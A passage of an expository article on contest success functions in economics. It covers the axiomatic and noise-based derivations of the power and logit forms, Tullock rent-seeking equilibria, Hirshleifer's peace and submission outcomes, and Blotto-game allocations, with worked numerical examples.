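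The logit form is more suitable when a player who makes no effort can still win. A candidate who does not campaign still gets votes from loyal supporters, and a defendant who hires no lawyer may win because the claim is weak. The logit form also fits contests in which a given difference in spending has the same effect at any level of spending. This assumption and the use of a single value of R are both more plausible when the contests are of similar size.

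When two players spend similar, substantial amounts, the choice between the power and logit forms may make little difference to the predicted chances. It matters much more in Blotto games, where a player can spend nothing on a battlefield. That player still has some chance of winning the battlefield under the logit form, but has none under the power form if the opponent spends anything there.

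## Where the two forms come from and what the probability means

Economists justify a contest success function in two main ways. One is to list properties that a contest ought to have and prove that only one formula has all of them. The other is to describe how a winner emerges, for example from effort combined with luck, and derive each player's probability of winning. Both methods lead to the power and logit forms, under assumptions that some contests do not meet.

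### Skaperdas's axioms

*Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) uses the first method. Its axioms cover contests with any number of players. Suppose A, B and C spend x, y and z, and their chances of winning are p_A, p_B and p_C.

- Probability: no chance is negative, p_A + p_B + p_C = 1, and anyone who spends something has some chance of winning.
- Monotonicity: a player's chance rises when that player spends more.
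- Anonymity: only spending counts. If A and B swap their spending, they also swap their chances.
- Consistency: in a contest between A and B alone, A's chance is p_A/(p_A + p_B). This is also A's chance in the full contest once an observer learns that C has not won.
- Independence: in a contest between A and B alone, A's chance depends on x and y but not on z.

Consistency alone would let C's spending, z, affect the contest between A and B, because p_A and p_B can both change with z. Independence rules this out. In a raffle where A, B and C hold 60, 40 and 100 tickets, their chances are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50. If C holds 300 tickets instead of 100, A's and B's chances fall to 0.15 and 0.10, but A is still 1.5 times as likely to win as B.

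Skaperdas calls independence the key axiom. Jia and colleagues trace it to R. Duncan Luce, who used it in 1959 to study how individuals choose between options.

### From the axioms to the formulas

The first step is to show that each player's spending enters the formula separately. Hold C's spending at some fixed amount and define

f_A(x) = p_A/p_C and f_B(y) = p_B/p_C.

By consistency, f_A(x) gives A's odds against C alone, and by independence those odds do not change with B's spending. In the same way, f_B(y) does not change with A's. Dividing one by the other gives

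p_A/p_B = f_A(x)/f_B(y).

This ratio does not depend on what C spends, so it holds for every z. Repeating the argument with B's spending held fixed gives a function f_C(z) for C. The three chances are proportional to these functions and add up to one, so

p_A = f_A(x) / (f_A(x) + f_B(y) + f_C(z)).

Anonymity makes the three functions identical, and monotonicity makes them increasing. The result is the additive form.

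To get the power form, Skaperdas adds scale invariance. For any positive number λ, the odds between A and B must then satisfy

f(λx)/f(λy) = f(x)/f(y).

Set y = 1 and write F(x) for f(x)/f(1). The condition becomes

F(λx) = F(λ)·F(x).

This is one of Cauchy's functional equations. It implies that F(4) is F(2) squared, F(8) is F(2) cubed and F(√2) is the square root of F(2). The value of F(2) therefore determines F at every rational power of 2, and because F is increasing, those values determine F everywhere else. Writing F(2) as 2^R gives F(x) = x^R everywhere, with R positive because F is increasing.

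To get the logit form, he replaces scale invariance with translation invariance, which for any added amount c requires

f(x + c)/f(y + c) = f(x)/f(y).

Now set y = 0 and write F(x) for f(x)/f(0). This gives

F(x + c) = F(x)·F(c),

and the only increasing solutions are F(x) = e^(Rx) with R positive. Dividing by f(0) is safe here. If f(0) were zero, a player who spent nothing against a positive amount would have no chance, and by translation invariance would still have none after both players added c. That contradicts the axiom that anyone who spends something has some chance.

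No additive rule can have both kinds of invariance unless spending has no effect. *New contest success functions* (2014) characterises the rules that satisfy a weighted mixture of the two requirements, a family that includes both of Skaperdas's forms. One intermediate rule is f(x) = (x + k)^R, which keeps the chances the same when x + k and y + k grow by the same percentage. With k = 0, this is the power form. As k becomes very large and R grows in proportion to it, the rule approaches the logit form.

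The proof needs at least three players, because a two-player contest contains no smaller contest for consistency and independence to restrict. Yu notes that Pavlo Blavatskyy found counterexamples to the two-player versions of these theorems. Alcalde and Dahm's serial form is another, because it violates Skaperdas's axioms only when a third player joins. Under the serial form with α = 1, a player who spends 60 is twice as likely to win as one who spends 40 if the third player spends nothing, but 2.5 times as likely if the third player also spends 40.

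Each battlefield in a Blotto game has only two contestants, so the axioms support the power form only if the modeller believes that the same rule would apply to a battlefield with three.

### Bias and head starts

Riis and Clark (1997), in a follow-up also called *Contest success functions*, drop anonymity. The functions f_A and f_B can then differ, but scale invariance still requires

f_A(λx)/f_A(x) = f_B(λy)/f_B(y).

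The left side contains only A's spending and the right side only B's, so both sides can depend only on λ. Both players must therefore have the same exponent, with f_A(x) = a_A·x^R and f_B(y) = a_B·y^R. The ratio a_A/a_B is the bias b. The same argument with translation invariance gives the biased logit form. In either case, the axioms allow one player's effort to count for more than the other's, but both players must have the same R.

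Rai and Sarin (2007), in *Generalized Contest Success Functions*, obtain the bias without giving up anonymity by letting each player have several inputs, some of them fixed, such as talent. If a player who spends x and has talent t has effective effort x^R·t^η, then A's bias is (t_A/t_B)^η, and two players with the same talent and spending have the same chance of winning. They also show that when scale invariance applies to money and talent together, the exponent on money can differ between players, provided each player's exponents on money and talent add up to the same total.

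Rai and Sarin think anonymity suits contests in which an administrator decides how effort counts. In wars, elections and sports, each side has its own way of turning resources into strength, so Rai and Sarin see less reason to assume that equal spending gives equal chances.

Riis and Clark also merge consistency and independence into a single condition, which excludes the logit form. The condition treats a player who spends nothing as absent. In a logit contest with R = 0.05, a player who spends 60 against an opponent's 40 wins with probability 0.731. If a third player joins and spends nothing, that player wins with probability 0.035, and the first player's chance falls to 0.705. Rai and Sarin point out that the logit form satisfies consistency and independence as separate axioms.

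A head start is effective effort that a player has before spending anything, and scale invariance rules it out. Suppose A, B and C buy 2, 1 and 0 tickets in a raffle where everyone also gets one free ticket. A holds 3 of the 6 tickets and wins with probability 1/2. If all three double their spending, A holds 5 of the 9 tickets and A's chance rises to 5/9, because the free tickets did not double.

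Yu therefore applies scale invariance only to the effect of effort, measured as the proportion by which one contestant's spending reduces another's chance of winning, compared with spending nothing. In the example, B wins with probability 1/3 but would win with probability 1/2 if A spent nothing, so A's effort reduces B's chance by a third. B's effort reduces A's chance from 3/5 to 1/2, or by a sixth. The ratio of these reductions is 2, and Yu requires it to stay the same when everyone scales their spending by the same factor. If everyone doubles their spending, the reductions become 4/9 and 2/9, so the ratio is still 2.

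With monotonicity, consistency and independence, this weaker condition gives each player a term of the form

h + a·x^R,

where the head start h is zero or positive and the weight a is positive. The head start and the weight can differ between players, but R cannot. Setting every h to zero gives the biased power form. Robson uses a different version, (h + a·x)^R, in which the exponent also applies to the head start. The two versions are the same only when R = 1.

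### When independence fails

Independence is implausible when two rivals resemble each other more than they resemble a third. Suppose firms A and B spend the same amount looking for a treatment for the same disease, using different methods. Exactly one method will work, and each is equally likely to be the right one, so each firm has a 1/2 chance of winning. Now firm C enters with B's method and the same spending. A still wins whenever its method works, so its chance stays at 1/2, while B and C have 1/4 each. C's entry has made A twice as likely to win as B, but independence requires A and B to remain equally likely to win, which would give each of the three firms 1/3.

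In an election, similarity can have an even larger effect. A candidate who enters with nearly the same programme as B may split B's vote and raise A's chance of winning. No additive rule allows this, because a new rival with any effective effort lowers the chance of every existing contestant who had some chance of winning.

Alliances cause a related problem, because the same forces can produce different predictions depending on how the analyst counts the players. If A spends 40 against a single rival who also spends 40, A's chance of winning is 0.5 in any unbiased contest. Suppose the rival is instead an alliance of two armies that spend 20 each, and the analyst enters them as separate players. A's chance is still 0.5 in a raffle, but in the power form it is 0.41 at R = 0.5 and 0.67 at R = 2, and in the logit form with R = 0.05 it is 0.58.

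Yu proves that only the raffle, with or without head starts, avoids this sensitivity. Under monotonicity, consistency and independence, each player's term must be h + x, where h is the head start and x is effort, if moving effort from one player to another is to leave everyone else's chances unchanged. Under any other additive rule, the modeller has to decide who counts as a single player before calculating the chances.

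### Effort plus luck

The second method assumes that spending produces output, luck affects that output, and the player with the higher output wins. The formula for the probability of winning then depends on how luck affects output and how luck is distributed.

Let A's output be x + ε_A and B's be y + ε_B, where the noise terms ε_A and ε_B are independent. Suppose each follows a Gumbel distribution, which approximates the largest of many random draws. The probability that a noise term is at most t is

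exp(−e^(−Rt)).

To calculate A's chance of winning, it helps to turn outputs into finishing times. Let T_A equal e raised to the power −R times A's output, so that a higher output means an earlier time. T_A is later than t when A's output is below −(ln t)/R, which means that ε_A is below −(ln t)/R − x. Putting this value into the Gumbel formula gives

P(T_A > t) = exp(−e^(Rx)·t).

This is the waiting time for an event that is equally likely to happen at every moment. For A, the event arrives at the rate α = e^(Rx), and for B it arrives at the rate β = e^(Ry). A wins by finishing first. The probability density of A finishing at time t is α·e^(−αt), and the probability that B has not finished by then is e^(−βt). Adding up over all possible times,

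p = ∫ α·e^(−αt)·e^(−βt) dt = α/(α + β) = e^(Rx) / (e^(Rx) + e^(Ry)),

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. This is the unbiased logit form. Jia and colleagues credit the result, for any number of players, to the economist Daniel McFadden's 1974 work on choice.

For the power form, luck multiplies effort instead of adding to it. A's output is x·θ_A and B's is y·θ_B. The probability that a noise factor θ is at most t is exp(−t^(−R)). Taking logarithms turns A's output into ln x + ln θ_A, where ln θ_A has the Gumbel distribution above. The same derivation then applies with ln x and ln y in place of x and y, so the rates become x^R and y^R, and A's chance takes the power form.

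In *A stochastic derivation of the ratio form of contest success functions*, Jia (2008) calls the distribution of θ the inverse exponential distribution and extends the result to biased contests. If A's noise factors tend to be larger than B's, A's rate becomes b·x^R.

#### What R measures

The standard deviation of the Gumbel noise is about 1.28/R, so a high R means little noise. At R = 0.05 it is about 26 units of spending, and a player who leads by 20 units wins with probability 0.73. At R = 0.5 it is 2.6 units, and the same lead makes victory almost certain.

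This also explains why R has a unit in the logit form but not in the power form. The noise is an amount of spending in the logit form and a percentage in the power form. In the power form, a noise factor whose logarithm is one standard deviation above average multiplies output by about 3.6 at R = 1, but by only 1.07 at R = 20. R then reflects how much luck a contest involves, which researchers can try to estimate from data.

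The inverse exponential distribution has a mean when R is above 1 and a variance when R is above 2. Jia and colleagues write that it has neither, which is true for the raffle, where R = 1 and very large strokes of luck are common enough to make average output infinite.

#### Other kinds of noise

The Gumbel distribution is convenient, but there is rarely a direct reason to assume it. Normally distributed noise seems at least as natural, and it leads to the probit form, in which p follows the cumulative normal curve. Jia and colleagues suggest that economists use this form less because it has no simple formula. The two forms give similar predictions. If the normal noise has the same standard deviation as the Gumbel noise at R = 0.05, a lead of 20 units gives a 0.71 chance of winning under the probit form and 0.73 under the logit form.

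As with the axioms, a two-player contest is not enough to single out one explanation, because different kinds of noise can produce the same formula. Hirshleifer and John Riley obtained the raffle in 1992 by multiplying each player's effort by exponentially distributed noise. This works for two players but not for three. If three players spend 60, 30 and 30, exponential noise gives the largest spender a chance of 0.53, while the raffle gives 0.50. According to Jia and colleagues, the power form requires the inverse exponential distribution when there are more than two players.

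The derivation of the additive form from the noise model assumes that each player's luck is independent, which can fail when rivals are similar. Firms B and C in the earlier example use the same method, so their luck is nearly the same, and the additive form no longer follows.

### Research races and officials

Some contests produce the formulas without a noise distribution chosen for convenience. *Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024) discusses an innovation contest in which a firm's effort is the number of ideas it tries out. All the ideas come from the same distribution, and the firm with the best idea wins. If A tries x ideas and B tries y, each of the x + y ideas is equally likely to be the best, so A wins with probability x/(x + y). This is the raffle formula, and it holds for any distribution of ideas that rules out ties.

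In a patent race, the first firm to succeed wins. If a firm that spends x makes its discovery at the constant rate x^R, the calculation with finishing times gives the power form directly. Jia and colleagues, citing work by Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe, report that the match is exact only if R is at most 1. The discount rate must also be close to zero, because a firm that discounts the future cares about when it wins as well as whether it wins. A deadline τ also changes the formula. If R = 1 and the firms spend x and y, neither succeeds in time with probability e^(−τ(x + y)), so their chances of winning add up to less than one.

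Fu and Lu (2008), in *A Micro Foundation of Generalized Multi-Prize Lottery Contests*, extend the noise model to contests with several prizes, awarded by rank of output. They prove that under plausible conditions such a contest is equivalent to a series of lotteries that use the power form.

Randomness can also come from the players' ignorance. In a model by Corchón and Dahm (2008), in *Foundations for Contest Success Functions*, an official gives the prize to the player they prefer, and luck plays no part. However, the players do not know the official's leaning θ, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Suppose the official values giving the prize to A at (1 − θ)·f(x) and giving it to B at θ·f(y). A then receives the prize if

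θ < f(x) / (f(x) + f(y)).

The probability that θ falls below the right-hand side equals the right-hand side itself, so A's chance of winning takes the additive form, which includes both the power and logit forms.

Corchón and Dahm prove that, with suitable preferences, this model can produce almost any smooth two-player rule in which each player's chance of winning rises with their own spending, falls with the rival's, and runs from zero to one. The model therefore shows how the power form could arise, but gives no reason to expect it over the alternatives.

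With three players, the model no longer produces the additive form. If A and B spend enough, the official prefers A at low values of θ and B at high values, and never prefers C. A small change in C's spending then affects nobody's chances, whereas in the additive form it would affect everyone's.

Jia and colleagues describe a similar model of a trial by Skaperdas and Samarth Vaidya, in which a judge updates a prior belief about the defendant's guilt using the evidence. If each side's evidence is proportional to its spending, and the judge weighs the two sides' evidence by a power of its ratio, the judge's final odds of guilt are b·(x/y)^R, where the bias b is the judge's odds before the trial. The judge's final belief in guilt equals the plaintiff's chance of winning only if the judge finds for the plaintiff with that same probability, which a judge who applies a fixed standard of proof would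 not do.

An organiser may also choose the rule. Jia and colleagues report a result by Ani Dasgupta and Kofi Nti that an organiser who cares almost entirely about total effort will choose the raffle if the only options are additive rules with diminishing returns. Gil Epstein and Shmuel Nitzan also allowed the winner-take-all rule and found that a government that puts enough weight on lobbying effort prefers winner-take-all to any power form with R up to 1.

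### A chance of winning or a share of the prize

Hirshleifer allows p to be read as either a probability of winning or a share of the prize, and the two readings describe different outcomes. A firm with a 0.6 chance of winning a licence worth 100 ends up with either 100 or nothing, whereas a firm with 60% of a market worth 100 ends up with 60.

When the prize has one winner, as with a licence or a parliamentary seat, p must be a probability, but when the prize is divisible, as with territory, sales or budgets, p can be a share. The noise derivations all produce a single winner, so they do not directly explain shares, but they can when the prize consists of many small contests. Suppose 10,000 customers each choose independently between two firms, and A wins each customer with probability 0.6. About 95% of the time, A's share of the customers will be between 0.59 and 0.61. If one scandal or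 one successful advertisement affects all the customers at once, the luck does not average out, and A's share can be far from 0.6.

Corchón and Dahm offer a separate foundation for shares, based on bargaining. In the solution that John Nash proposed, the parties choose the division that maximises the product of their gains. If the parties have unequal bargaining power, each gain enters the product with its own exponent. Let A's share be s and let f(x) and f(y) be the exponents, so that effort determines bargaining power. The parties then maximise

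s^f(x) · (1 − s)^f(y).

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives f(x)/s = f(y)/(1 − s), so s = f(x)/(f(x) + f(y)), which is again the additive form. Unlike the model with the official, this model works for any number of players. Corchón and Dahm also connect Che and Gale's linear rule with a bargaining solution based on equal sacrifice.

### Adding up battlefields

The two readings give the same payoffs when players are risk-neutral (they care only about their average winnings) and value several battlefields at the sum of their separate values. A receives p_i·w_i from battlefield i, for certain if p_i is A's share of it and on average if p_i is A's chance of winning it. A's objective is therefore the sum of p_i·w_i over all battlefields, as in the fixed-budget model.

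Robson derives this formula for chances by assuming that players are risk-neutral and that the results on different battlefields are statistically independent. The independence assumption is unnecessary. Let W_i equal 1 if A wins battlefield i and 0 otherwise, so that A's total winnings are w_1·W_1 + … + w_n·W_n. The average of W_i is p_i, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are related, so the formula follows. Robson instead proves it by adding one battlefield at a time. Once there are already two or more battlefields, the proof counts the value of the new one too many times, although the result is correct.

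The formula does not need independence, which is useful because results on different battlefields are often related. In an election, district results are correlated partly because a national scandal can reduce a party's vote in every district. If the party's chance of winning each district is held fixed, this correlation does not change the number of seats it should expect to win, but it can change its chance of winning a majority.

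Risk-averse players, who prefer a certain amount to a gamble with the same average, do care how the results are related. Suppose two battlefields are worth 100 each, A wins each with probability 0.5, and A's utility is the square root of total winnings. The table compares three ways the results could be related.

| Results on the two battlefields | Chance of winning 0, 1 or 2 | Average winnings | Average square root |
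|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 100 | 8.54 |
| Always the same winner | 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 100 | 7.07 |
| Always different winners | 0, 1, 0 | 100 | 10.00 |

A's average winnings are the same in every row, but A prefers the last row because it involves no risk. If A instead received a half share of each battlefield, A would also get 100 for certain, which has a value of 10.

Risk aversion can also change how A allocates resources. Suppose another allocation would give A chances of 0.9 and 0.1, with independent results. The average payoff is still 100, but the average square root is 9.47, compared with 8.54 for two even chances. A risk-averse player would choose the uneven allocation, while a risk-neutral player would be indifferent. If p is a share, both allocations give A exactly 100, so risk aversion doesn't favor either one.

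With a single prize and a fixed budget, none of this affects behaviour, because players commit their whole budget under either reading. With several battlefields, risk aversion can also make the game no longer constant-sum. If both players value winnings by their square root, their values add up to 17.1 in the first row of the table and 20 in the last. Both would prefer the last row, so von Neumann's minimax theorem no longer applies. When p is a share, this problem arises only if players randomise, because any pair of definite allocations produces a division with no risk.

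## Spending in a single lottery contest

Suppose a single prize is worth V to each player and each unit of effort costs one unit. Player A, who spends x and wins with probability p, maximises V·p − x, so A spends more as long as another unit raises p by more than 1/V. The thresholds below all depend on this cost of effort, and fixed budgets change them.

### Equal players under the power form

Let n players compete under the power form with b = 1. A's marginal return is R·p(1 − p)/x however many rivals there are, so A's best positive amount satisfies

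V·R·p(1 − p)/x = 1.

If everyone spends the same amount, p is 1/n, and solving for x gives

x = R·V(n − 1)/n².

With two players and a prize of 100, each spends 25 at R = 1. Each wins half the time, so each expects to gain 50 − 25 = 25. At R = 2, each spends 50, so their combined spending equals the prize and neither expects to gain anything.

Rent dissipation is the players' total spending as a share of the prize. Here it equals R(n − 1)/n. In a raffle (R = 1) for a prize of 100, two players spend 25 each, three spend about 22 each and ten spend 9 each, so dissipation rises from 50% to 67% and then 90%.

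When R is below 1, dissipation stays below R however many players compete. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, argue that entry costs consume most of the rest of the prize. Suppose R = 0.5, the prize is 100 and entry costs 5.5. Ten players enter, because each then expects to gain exactly 5.5 before paying the fee, and an eleventh would gain less than the fee. They spend 45 on the contest and 55 on fees, which together equal the prize.

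Equal spending is an equilibrium only if nobody would rather stay out. Each player's expected gain is

V/n − x = V·[n − R(n − 1)]/n²,

which is at least zero when R is at most n/(n − 1). The threshold is 2 for two players, 1.5 for three and 1.11 for ten. The condition is also sufficient. When R is above 1, A's returns first increase and then diminish, so A's payoff has only one peak at positive spending, and the only alternative worth checking is to spend nothing.

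Above the threshold, a pure equilibrium may still exist in which some players spend nothing. With three players, R = 1.8 and a prize of 100, two players can spend 45 each while the third spends nothing, because any amount the third player spent would exceed their expected winnings.

### Tullock's puzzle

If R = 3, the formula for two players gives spending of 75 each, or 150 in total, for a prize of 100. Gordon Tullock repeatedly returned to this result in the 1980s because it seemed to show that competition for a privilege could waste more than the privilege was worth. Experimenters tested the 150% prediction in the laboratory.

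The first-order condition is misleading here because it compares x only with slightly larger and smaller amounts. Against a rival who spends 75, A expects to lose 25 by also spending 75. Spending 45 or 90 would lose 27, so 75 is better than nearby amounts. But A could avoid any loss by spending nothing. B could then win with a tiny amount, and A would want to spend again, so no pair of definite amounts is stable.

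Tullock suggested in 1984 that a second-order condition might fail, in which case the formula's solution would not be a peak. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, point out that the condition always holds with two players, so the solution is a peak, but the payoff there is negative.

They also prove that average total spending cannot exceed the prize in any equilibrium, pure or mixed. A player who spends nothing cannot lose money, so each player's expected gain in equilibrium must be at least zero. The two gains add up to V minus average total spending, so that spending cannot be more than V. The proof works for any rule under which the two players' chances of winning sum to one.

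The equilibrium analysis assumes that players judge their chances correctly. Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, shows that spending can exceed the prize when players overestimate the effect of their own effort. But when overconfidence is already high relative to the number of players, a further rise in it reduces spending. Laboratory subjects also often spend more than the equilibrium amount.

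### Mixed equilibria above R = 2

Baye and colleagues first solved the game with spending in whole units, where Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. For example, if R = 3 and the prize is worth 3 units, each player spends 0 with probability 1/7, 1 with probability 3/7 and 2 with probability 3/7. Each amount then yields an expected gain of 3/14. In a symmetric equilibrium with a prize of Q units, the players' combined spending averages at least 1 − 2/Q of the prize's value, or 98% when Q is 100. If players can spend any fraction of a unit, together they spend the prize's full value on average.

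This left open what the continuous equilibrium looks like. *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests* (Ewerhart, 2014) showed that players choose from an infinite list of separate amounts that approach zero. With R = 3 and a prize of 100, each player spends 60.1 with probability 0.79, 14.4 with probability 0.14, 4.7 with probability 0.04, and smaller amounts the rest of the time. Each player spends 50 on average.

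The gaps arise because spending 30, for instance, is too little to compete with a rival who spends 60 and more than A needs against one who spends 14. The proof starts from the fact that every amount a player uses must yield the same expected gain. Because the power form is smooth, this gain is an analytic function, which can be constant on an interval only if it is constant everywhere.

The list has no smallest amount. If it had a smallest amount z, a player who spent z would never spend more than the rival, so the rival's chance of winning, 1 − p, would always be at least 1/2. The first-order condition requires the average of V·R·p(1 − p) to equal z, so the average of V·p would be at most 2z/R, which is less than z when R exceeds 2. The player would then lose money on average and do better by staying out.

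The two players together can still spend more than the prize in a particular contest. In the example, both choose 60.1 in 63% of contests, for a total of about 120. Ewerhart finds that such overspending becomes almost certain as R falls towards 2, though the excess is then small because both players nearly always spend slightly more than 50.

At the other extreme is the all-pay auction, in which the larger spender always wins. With a prize of 100 and two players, each spends a random amount between 0 and 100, again averaging 50. Baye, de Vries and Kovenock (1999) calculate in *The incidence of overdissipation* that total spending exceeds the prize half the time with two players, and 44% of the time as the number of players becomes very large.

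The equal averages follow from a more general result. Alcalde and Dahm (2010), in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, prove that a wide class of contests has an equilibrium with the same payoffs, average spending and chances of winning as the all-pay auction, even when the players value the prize differently. For the power form, this holds when R is at least 2. An economist who only needs these averages can therefore replace a contest with R = 3 by the much simpler auction, but the distribution of spending and the chance of overspending will differ.

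That shortcut would be risky if the contest had other equilibria with different averages. For two players, *Revenue ranking of optimally biased contests* (Ewerhart, 2017) proves that the equilibrium is unique when R is at most 2, and *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest* (Ewerhart, 2024) proves that there is exactly one equilibrium in randomised strategies. For more players, Cornes and Hartley prove uniqueness in contests with diminishing returns, which include the power form with R up to 1.

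### Players who value the prize differently

If A values the prize at V_A and B values it at V_B, the two first-order conditions have the same p(1 − p), so x/y = V_A/V_B. Each player spends in proportion to their own valuation:

x = R·V_A·p(1 − p) and y = R·V_B·p(1 − p), with p = V_A^R / (V_A^R + V_B^R).

In a raffle where the prize is worth 100 to A and 50 to B, A spends 22.2 and B spends 11.1. The total of 33.3 is less than the 37.5 two players would spend if both valued the prize at 75. A expects to gain 44, which is less than the 50 A would get from a free coin toss. Corchón shows that A prefers the raffle to a coin toss only when the prize is worth more than about 2.4 times as much to A as to B.

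Unequal valuations also lower the largest R at which a pure equilibrium exists. B's expected gain is V_B·(1 − p)·(1 − R·p), so if A is the stronger player, B takes part only when R·p is at most 1. With valuations of 100 and 50, this condition fails once R exceeds about 1.38.

Between that value and 2, A spends a fixed amount while B randomises between spending nothing and spending one positive amount. Ewerhart and, separately, Feng and Lu worked out this kind of equilibrium in 2017. A's amount makes B indifferent between competing and staying out, and B competes just often enough to make A's amount worth spending. The table shows the results for valuations of 100 and 50.

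| R | A's average spending | B's average spending | Chance that B competes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 1 | 33.3 |
| 1.38 | 27.7 | 13.8 | 1 | 41.5 |
| 1.5 | 26.5 | 13.2 | 0.79 | 39.7 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 0.50 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 0.50 | 37.5 |

Making the contest more sensitive to effort raises total spending only until B starts staying out of the contest. With equal players, total spending rises up to R = 2.

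If both players value the prize at V, they spend the same amount whatever the bias b is, because both first-order conditions give spending of R·V·p(1 − p). A therefore wins with probability b/(1 + b). In a raffle for a prize of 100, each player spends 25 when b = 1, 22 when b = 2 and 8 when b = 10.

With three or more players, the weakest may spend nothing. Suppose two players in a raffle value the prize at 100 and spend 25 each. A third player's first unit of spending would buy about a 1/50 chance of winning, which is worthwhile only if that player values the prize at more than 50. Corchón derives the general condition for the raffle. For other values of R, Ewerhart (2026) proves in *Solving the n-player Tullock contest* that arithmetic and roots are generally not enough to express the players' spending, chances or payoffs.

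### The logit form

Under the logit form with b = 1, the marginal return is R·p(1 − p), which never exceeds R/4. If both players value the prize at V and R·V is at most 4, no unit of spending is worth more than it costs, whatever the rival does, so neither player spends anything and each has an even chance of winning. With R = 0.05, this holds for any prize worth up to 80.

If R·V is above 4, no pure equilibrium exists:

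- If the players spend equal amounts, including nothing, another unit is worth R·V/4 to each of them. This is more than 1, so both want to spend more.
- If one player leads, that player must have stopped where V·R·p(1 − p) = 1. The trailing player has the same marginal return, so another unit would just pay for itself. But the trailing player also has increasing returns, so a slightly larger increase would more than pay for itself.

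In the power form, two players who both spend z have a marginal return of R/(4z). This return falls as both spend more, and they stop when it reaches 1/V. In the logit form, the marginal return at equal spending is R/4 however much they spend, so the incentive to spend more does not weaken as both players raise their spending together.

*Equilibrium in the symmetric Hirshleifer contest* (Ewerhart and Sun, 2018) proves that this contest has only one equilibrium, in which players randomise over a finite number of amounts that always includes zero. With R = 0.05 and a prize of 100, each player spends nothing with probability 0.40 and 35.5 with probability 0.60, and expects to gain 28.6. If the prize were 80, neither player would spend anything and each would expect to gain 40, so both are better off competing for the smaller prize.

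### Peace and submission

Hirshleifer called it "peace" when neither player spends anything and "submission" when only one player does. He argued that the power form's inability to produce either outcome was a "crucial flaw", since both occur in the world.

Under the power form, peace, where no one spends anything, cannot be an equilibrium, because a player's chance of winning jumps if they alone spend even a tiny amount. Submission, where only one of two players spends, also fails. The winner could always gain by spending less, as long as the amount stayed above zero, so no amount is best. Once the winner's spending was small enough, the loser could also gain by spending a small amount.

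The logit form allows both. In Hirshleifer's example of submission, R is 0.04 and the prize is worth 400 to A and 100 to B. B's R·V is 4, so B spends nothing. A spends 65.8, wins with probability 0.933 and expects to gain 307, while B expects to gain 6.7. Whenever the valuations differ, a pure equilibrium can have at most one active player. An extra unit of spending raises either player's chance of winning by the same amount, which would have to equal both 1/V_A and 1/V_B if both players were active.

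Hirshleifer's claim is correct for pure equilibria with two players, but not much beyond them. The weaker player in the table above stays out half the time under the power form at R = 2, and the third player in the raffle always stays out. The two forms differ more sharply on peace, which the power form never produces, though it can come very close. With R = 0.04 and a prize of 100, two players spend 1 each, which few observers of a real conflict could tell from peace.

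Peace occurs in the logit model because effort is too ineffective relative to the value of the prize, and it ends if the prize becomes valuable enough. It has little to do with agreement or deterrence.

Ewerhart's 2021 paper on military conflict completes the two-player analysis. It proves that the equilibrium is unique for any pair of valuations and adds two equilibrium types to Hirshleifer's. In "insurgency", the stronger player spends a fixed amount, while the weaker one usually spends nothing but occasionally spends more than the stronger. In "war", both players randomise.

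Suppose R = 0.05 and B values the prize at 100. If A values it at 209 or more, B submits, even though B would fight for the prize if A were absent. If A values it at 200, A spends 42, and B spends nothing 96% of the time and 62 otherwise. As A's valuation falls further towards 100, the outcome changes from insurgency to war. Cheaper or more effective weapons have the same effect in the model as a higher valuation, so Ewerhart concludes that advances in weaponry tend to start conflicts more often than they end them.

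### More than two players under the logit form

In *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, Ewerhart and Sun (2024) find that when noise is high or intermediate (R is low or moderate), the equilibrium is pure and at most one player spends anything. When noise is low, there are many equilibria, in which some players randomise and others may not.

*The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* narrows these down. Once R is high enough, each player either sometimes spends nearly as much as the second-highest valuation or never spends anything. At least two players spend, and anyone whose valuation is below the second-highest spends nothing. Even identical players can split this way, so three players who all value the prize at 100 may have different expected gains.

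The paper presents effective passivity as a distinctive feature of Hirshleifer's model, but at high R a passive player gains very little. Under a bound the paper takes from earlier work, a player who sometimes spends nothing can expect to gain at most n(n − 1)/R. With three players, R = 5 and a prize of 100, the bound is 1.2, so a player who spends nothing wins at most 1.2% of the time. The power form also has equilibria with passive players. In the one that Alcalde and Dahm constructed, only the two players with the highest valuations take part.

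## Blotto games with the power form

With fixed budgets, players decide only how to divide them among the battlefields. Friedman solved this problem for the raffle in *Game-Theory Models in the Allocation of Advertising Expenditures* (1958). Robson later extended the solution to battlefields that differ in their bias b_i and exponent R_i, as long as no exponent exceeds 1.

### Deriving the equilibrium

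Suppose both players attach the same value w_i to battlefield i. A's marginal return there is w_i·R_i·p_i(1 − p_i)/x_i. If it were higher in one battlefield than in another, A would gain by moving a little from the second to the first. In equilibrium it must therefore equal the same number, λ_A, in every battlefield. The same reasoning applies to B:

w_i·R_i·p_i(1 − p_i)/x_i = λ_A

w_i·R_i·p_i(1 − p_i)/y_i = λ_B

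The left-hand sides differ only in their denominators, and dividing the first equation by the second gives y_i/x_i = λ_A/λ_B. The ratio of B's spending to A's is therefore the same on every battlefield. Since each player's spending adds up to their budget, this ratio is X_B/X_A, denoted ρ.

A's odds in battlefield i are then b_i/ρ^(R_i), so

p_i = b_i / (b_i + ρ^(R_i)).

The chances in each battlefield follow from the budgets, the bias and the exponent, and do not depend on the values w_i. Substituting p_i into A's first-order condition shows that A's spending on battlefield i is proportional to

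k_i = w_i·b_i·R_i·ρ^(R_i) / (b_i + ρ^(R_i))².

A and B each send the fraction k_i/(k_1 + … + k_n) of their own budget to battlefield i.

Suppose A has 60 units, B has 40, and an unbiased raffle decides each of three battlefields worth 5, 3 and 2. Then ρ is 2/3, and the k_i are 1.2, 0.72 and 0.48. A allocates 30, 18 and 12 units to the battlefields, and B allocates 20, 12 and 8. A wins each battlefield with probability 0.6, so A expects to win 6 of the total value of 10, and B expects to win 4.

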